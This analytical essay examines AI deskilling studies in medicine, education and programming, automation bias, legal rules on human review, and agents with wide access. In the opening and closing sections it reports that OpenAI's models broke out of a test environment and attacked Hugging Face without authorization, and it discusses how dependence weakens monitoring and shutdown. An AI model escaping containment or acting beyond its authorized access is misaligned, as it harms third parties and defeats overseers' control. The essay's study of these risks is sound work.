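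If attention is limited, present harms can also take it from larger ones. Price and Connelly make this charge against Nature. They argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about one in 100.

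Price and Connelly propose commercial aviation's accident rate, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk that people should accept from AI. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 800 deaths. By this measure even a tiny risk deserves attention, and several leading AI scientists think the real risk is much larger. Price and Connelly admit that the comparison with the space shuttle Challenger is imperfect, because its engineers had helped to design the system whose failure they predicted, while the scientists who warn about superintelligence are judging a machine that nobody has built.

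The calculation also leaves out whether attention does any good. If spending a million pounds lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, it saves 800 lives on average, but if researchers have no idea how to lower it, the money saves nobody. The same million might be certain to free several wrongly imprisoned people. The fourth premise therefore depends on how much people can do about each harm as well as on how large the harm is.

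A focus on present harms can still leave some of them out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns against treating extinction as the most important risk, but says the usual focus on immediate harms also fails to describe what AI does in poorer countries. It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models.

Events in 2026 have made it harder to divide harms into present and speculative ones. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which critics in 2023 would have called a hypothetical danger. An engineer who works out how the models escaped is dealing with a present harm and learning about a possible future one, but studying the incident would do almost nothing to help police decide whether to trust a face-recognition match.

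## What is known about dependence on AI tools and deference to them

Dennett predicted that people would lose the skills they left to machines, trust machines more than they should, and give them unwarranted authority. Researchers have tested the first two predictions in experiments. The evidence on the third comes mostly from laws and from how institutions use AI.

In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, over a tenth of the world's population. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66 per cent of US doctors reported using AI at work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. These figures measure use rather than dependence. A doctor who has AI tidy her notes and a doctor who has it examine scans both count as users, but only the second risks losing a skill that patients need.

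### Doctors working without the tool

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from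 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The AI tool may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

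In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations when they had the tool, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. Their own performance may have dropped by six points, with the tool making up only about half of the loss. Or something else about those months may have lowered detection both with and without the tool. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, since the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after adjustment.

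If the first explanation is right, trials that compare AI-assisted examinations with unassisted ones by the same doctors could overstate the benefit of AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have done so. In the second period, detection was 2.9 points higher with the tool than without it, but still 3.1 points below the original level.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, and called it an early signal. A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

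| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

In the Polish study, the doctors were still using AI on other days, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That would make permanent loss of skill less of a worry, but it would not help a patient whose doctor uses the tool every day and has to work without it when it fails.

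The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about 17 months longer on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team describes, found no decline in unassisted detection but has the same problem. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors.

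### Students and an answer machine

Dennett worried about people losing skills they already had. A beginner who leaves the work to a machine may never learn those skills. The experiments on beginners are stronger because researchers can randomly assign the tool.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise with only books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 as well, or with a tutoring version that had been given the solutions and common mistakes and instructed to offer hints rather than answers. The table adds the estimated effects in *Generative AI Can Harm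 Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, to the average score of the students without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did about 50 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. The chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it repeatedly, but they concluded that its mistakes were not the main problem. Students most often typed "What is the answer?" and so missed the practice they needed. They also did not realize that they had learned less, which is a different error from the delusions about machines that Dennett warned against.

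The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores and avoided the harm, but it produced no gain in the exam. Other designs have done better. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants in which those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, against about 2 per cent for those who received no help. The effect therefore depends on what the tool gives the learner, and tools that supply answers on request are the easiest to misuse.

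Teachers' dependence on AI may also harm their students, even those who don't use it themselves. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a draft study of 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish experiments, thinks that teachers let AI write lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough. The draft had not passed peer review.

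### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17 points.) The largest difference was in debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught them how the library works. The AI group was not significantly faster either,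 because some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
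| Had AI fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Random assignment shows that giving people the assistant reduced what they learned on average. But the programmers chose how to use it, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or already understood more. The groups are also tiny. The results therefore don't show that asking for explanations would have helped those who delegated everything.

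Similar caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard. People also asked more often when help was cheaper. If that holds elsewhere, free and instant assistants will encourage dependence more than tools that charge money or take effort to consult.

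In the first of the programming experiment's early trials, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After Shen and Tamkin made the instructions stricter, about a quarter still did. Some of them probably just wanted to finish a paid task quickly, but it is hard for people to keep up a skill if they use the tool even when they are paid to work without it.

Over a longer period, the same tool can produce both outcomes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even if one used it to practise more and the other used it to avoid practising. The website could not prevent AI use, but some international contests test entrants in person without it. The results are consistent with those contests screening out programmers who did not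 keep practising. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that AI made anyone better or worse.

### The essay-writing study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and her colleagues asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in this group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers suggested that users were building up a "cognitive debt".

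The headlines went much further than the evidence. In a published critique, Miloš Stanković and colleagues questioned the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how the team reported its results. Weaker brain activity during a task is also not the same as brain damage. People do less mental work when they add up a bill with a calculator than with a pencil, but that doesn't mean the calculator harms their brains.

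Only the last session could have shown a lasting effect. Eighteen people returned for it and switched conditions, so former ChatGPT users wrote without help. They still showed weaker connections than people who had practised without help, but they also had less practice at writing unaided. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT makes people stupid. The difficulty in quoting the essays is the more useful finding, because a person who cannot remember an essay has probably not learned much from writing it.

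### Whether any loss lasts

The experiments with students and programmers show that AI affected learning, because researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without it. But they measured learning over only an hour or two and tested it straight afterwards. The colonoscopy studies cover months of real work, but they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. No study has yet combined random assignment with a follow-up long enough to show that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

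*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) claims that nobody has the means to find out whether AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can test what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these records don't show what users could do without the tool.

Some hints come from research on satellite navigation, an older tool that was one of Dennett's examples. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported testing the spatial memory of 50 drivers. They retested 13 of them three years after the first tests, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used navigation most in the meantime. Thirteen people are too few to settle anything, but the study is one of the few to follow the same people for years.

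Dennett also wrote in his essay for Edge that people were putting civilization "on auto-pilot", and pilots have faced that problem for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is discouraging for AI, which takes over mental tasks. Pilots at least have simulators and compulsory tests, while few other professions make people prove that they can still work without their tools. The US aviation regulator has also advised pilots to rely less on the autopilot, as Bastani and colleagues point out.

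### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A person may do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated this kind of oversight in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Students who had only instruments noticed 97 per cent of certain events. Those who also had a usually reliable automatic aid noticed 59 per cent of the same events when the aid missed them, although their instruments were working perfectly.

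Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the first kind in a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could see ChatGPT's recommendations for each. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The doctors could ignore the advice, but those who received the errors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

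If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. If correct advice raised a doctor's score by 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by 28, a hospital would still gain on average from using the tool as long as fewer than about 15 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. The trial cannot show the real balance of benefit and harm, because every doctor in it had AI. It was also small and used written cases instead of patients. But it does show that a short course in AI is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

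Experienced people are less likely to defer to an AI system when it is wrong, but they still often do. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. Dennett's first two predictions therefore reinforce each other, because people who have lost a skill, or never learned it, are less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

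### Rejecting good advice

Dennett wrote that the human tendency is "always to over-endow" machines with understanding. "Always" is too strong, because people also ignore machines that are right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median scores were 76 and 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent. The researchers had written careful instructions for it, so some of the gap may reflect how the doctors phrased their questions. But many doctors evidently had access to better advice than they used.

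Something similar may have happened in Norway, where AI did not help the experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. Some doctors find its sound signal particularly disturbing, and false alarms are tiring. The experienced doctors may also have had little to gain because they already found most of the larger polyps.

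Some tools improve results. A review of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* adds that nobody yet knows whether the extra detection prevents deaths, since many of the additional adenomas are very small. Doctors using AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, and some of these procedures may have been unnecessary.

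The evidence is stronger for breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that radiologists missed a greater number of dangerous cancers because they trusted the AI. A hospital that refused such a tool because it feared dependence would probably find fewer cancers.

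### When the output decides

The Swedish system also had some authority, because the risk score it gave each mammogram determined whether one radiologist or two would examine the image. A person still made every diagnosis, and the researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it. The system's limited role met the standard that a machine should have authority when no available alternative would do better.

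Other institutions have given machines more authority with less evidence. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer program had flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the report and said that the program was simple sorting software, not AI. The case is relevant either way, because a doctor who approves a rejection in 1.2 seconds has left the decision to the software.

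In January 2026 the state of Utah went further and began a trial that openly removes the doctor from some decisions. An AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the system can act by itself. This gives it real but narrow authority over patients, and patients are also at risk if they run out of medicine because no doctor is available.

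Europe has the strictest law on human review. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a person consents, but that person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a lender cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the decision letter.

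For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also lists automation bias as a danger they should be aware of. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The United States has no general requirement of this kind. Since 2025 California has required a licensed clinician, rather than AI, to make any health insurer's decision that treatment is medically unnecessary. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, began testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain procedures in advance, but a clinician has to review any refusal.

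A rule that a person must make the decision does not guarantee that the person thinks about the case. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He warned that such rules can make a faulty system look safe. California's privacy regulator has written a better definition of human involvement, which businesses will have to follow from January 2027. Under it, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

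Even this definition assumes that the reviewer still has the skill to disagree. An institution could test this by slipping wrong recommendations into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, though no law described here requires such a test. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Dennett's proposed test for licensed operators relied on much the same idea.

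### Capable agents with wide access

Dennett expected the danger to come from machines that were "basically clueless", but by 2026 some of the systems with the widest access were highly capable. Companies let AI agents run programs, use passwords and connect to other computers, because an agent that has to ask permission for every step saves little time. OpenAI's models used considerable skill to break out of a test environment and attack Hugging Face, which no one had authorized them to do.

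Dennett's worry about dependence bears on the machine takeover he dismissed, because a machine has less need to seize control if people have already given it access to the things it would have to control. Each decision to give it access can be as sensible as using a calculator. But if the machine later pursues a task by means that nobody intended, a more capable machine can do more harm with the same access.

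Loss of skill and misplaced trust make such agents harder to supervise. Shen and Tamkin point out that people need to understand code to oversee systems that write it, and debugging ability suffered most in their experiment. Supervision also takes time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which breaks its instructions. A person who spent ten seconds on each action would need nearly 28 hours to check them all. If the person checked a random 5 per cent, they would miss the bad action 19 times in 20. Companies can use a second AI system to check the first, but then they depend on that system as well.

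Dependence also weakens the most obvious safeguard, which is to switch the machine off. Pinker argued, correctly, that even a malevolent computer would need people to supply its power. But suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, order drugs and monitor patients, and no longer has staff who can do this work by hand. If the agent starts to behave strangely, the managers may keep it running because stopping it would harm patients, even if it has no desires and does nothing to resist being switched off.

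Most of the known incidents happened during tests, and the companies were able to stop the agents, so these incidents do not show that people have lost control of the systems they rely on. The warnings Dennett wanted about what a system cannot do are still not enough, because the incidents show that the owners of a capable agent also need to know what it can do that nobody asked for, and have to limit its access before they come to depend on it.
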